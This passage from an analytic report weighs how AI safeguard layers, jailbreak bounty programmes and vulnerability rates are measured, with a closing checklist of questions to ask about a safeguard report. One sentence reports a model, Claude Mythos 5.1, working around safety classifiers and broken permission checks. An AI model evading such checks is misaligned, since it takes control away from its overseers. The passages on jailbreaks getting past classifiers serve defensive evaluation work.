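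Cunningham and colleagues also tested the detectors on about 7,000 stored exchanges from earlier red-teaming. The probe did almost as well as the larger classifier, and combining the two did substantially better than either alone, while combining the larger classifier with the smaller one helped only a little. The probe's scores correlated less with the larger classifier's than the smaller classifier's did, which fits the argument for combining detectors that work in different ways.

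That result has three limits. A correlation between scores isn't a joint miss rate. The researchers also chose the weights for each pair of detectors using the same data on which they compared the pairs, though equal weights worked nearly as well for the probe and the larger classifier. Finally, nobody had designed the stored attacks to beat the new combination. The published results for Google's Gemini probe cascade share this last limit, since they measure classification errors on test prompts rather than the success of attacks on a complete system.

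### Replacing the answer in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a pipeline with a different corrector. When a classifier flags a cybersecurity request to Claude Fable 5, the system notifies the user and sends the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A false alarm therefore gives the user a less capable model instead of a refusal. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi complains that a very broad range of biology questions also causes this switch. Such complaints show that false alarms occur, but they don't measure how often.

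In its system card for Fable 5, Anthropic reports that the model performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests, because the classifiers detect the tasks and trigger a switch to Opus 4.8. This result is for the whole system. It suggests that the gate has high recall on undisguised tasks, but it doesn't show how well the gate detects tasks that someone is trying to hide.

In June 2026, the US government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. That figure is the classifier's recall on one known technique. Anthropic also says the new classifier flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often, but doesn't say by how much.

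The false-positive rate for Fable 5 depends on which requests count as sound. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four classes, from prohibited to benign. It deliberately blocks many "low-risk dual use" requests, such as those to look for vulnerabilities that other tools can already find, to reduce the chance of missing dangerous ones. The gate has many more false positives if these requests count as sound than if only benign ones do.

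Anthropic has also drafted a scale that rates jailbreaks from zero to four. The rating depends on how much ability a technique adds beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to turn into an attack and how easy it is to find. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A technique that adds no new ability gets a zero however reliably it works, whereas a simple count of vulnerabilities would include it like any other. This matters for the Amazon technique because Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. Companies have an interest in giving their own failures low ratings, so the scale would be more useful if outside testers applied it.

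Some failures come from the model rather than the user. Anthropic reports that its internal monitoring of a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, detected it working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. This rate counts only detected cases, so the true rate could be higher.

### What a discovery rate measures

Attacking the finished system can reveal problems that component tests would miss. During development and red-teaming, Cunningham and colleagues found that bugs in the surrounding software could work as jailbreaks. Even a perfect classifier can't help if the software doesn't send it the text or ignores its output. End-to-end results also reflect any tendency of the layers to fail on the same attacks, and human attackers can try another approach when one fails.

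Such tests can also measure how much a successful attack degrades the model's answers. Two attacks on Anthropic's oldest design reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. An attack that damages the answers this much is less dangerous than OpenAI's automated jailbreak, which reduced performance by less than one percentage point.

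The vulnerability rates in the table rest on few events, so the steady improvement they seem to show is uncertain. An exact 95% interval runs from about 10 to 32 vulnerabilities per million queries for the oldest design, and from 0.1 to 28 for the latest. Together, the three newer designs had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the oldest design's rate. If all the designs were equally robust, a result at least this favourable to the newer ones would occur about 4% of the time. This is moderate evidence that reading prompts and answers together helps, but it isn't enough to rank the three newer designs.

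Cunningham and colleagues also changed the campaign for the last two designs. They replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and paid less for attacks that worked on fewer questions. They also let testers send queries without using up credits. Testers may send more queries per discovery when queries are free, which would lower the vulnerability rate even if the system were no safer.

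The rate measures how hard it was for a particular group of testers to find a weakness, given their skills, tools and rewards. It isn't the probability that a harmful request succeeds, because someone who discovers a working technique can use it again and share it. If 200 people learn a technique and each sends 50 harmful requests, one discovery could lead to 10,000 harmful answers.

The results for the first two-stage version depended on who tested it. No participant in the bounty programme found a jailbreak that answered all eight questions in sufficient detail. But Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and substantial effort.

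Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the latest version either, in an estimated 1,736 hours of attempts. The rule used for an audit that finds no faults also applies here. If discoveries occurred at a constant rate, the result would still be compatible with one discovery every 580 hours. Ten people working full time would reach that total in about a week and a half. More skilled attackers might need less time, and a fixed group might find nothing more however long it tried.

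End-to-end attacks are better at finding weaknesses than at estimating the share of harmful requests that succeed. Estimating that share requires running a labelled sample, representative of expected use, through the complete system. False alarms require measuring ordinary traffic separately, because attackers send few ordinary requests.

### Questions to ask about a safeguard report

1. Which layers were running during the test? The answer should mention the model's own refusals, every gate, the corrector and any account bans.
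2. Does each stage's recall refer to the same kind of fault? If not, the recalls can't be multiplied.
3. Where did the test items come from, and had the developers already used them to improve the system?
4. What was the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic at the same threshold, and which borderline requests counted as harmless?
5. How many harmful items got past every layer, and how many did the testers try? Counts allow a reader to calculate a confidence interval.
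6. What does the user receive after a flag, and what happens if a check doesn't finish?
7. Who attacked the system, for how long, with what tools and rewards, and could they see the gate's verdicts?
8. How serious were the successful attacks, and how much of the model's ability did they preserve?
9. Did the company release the same version that the testers attacked? If it changed the safeguards afterwards, did anyone try new attacks on the final version and measure its false alarms again?
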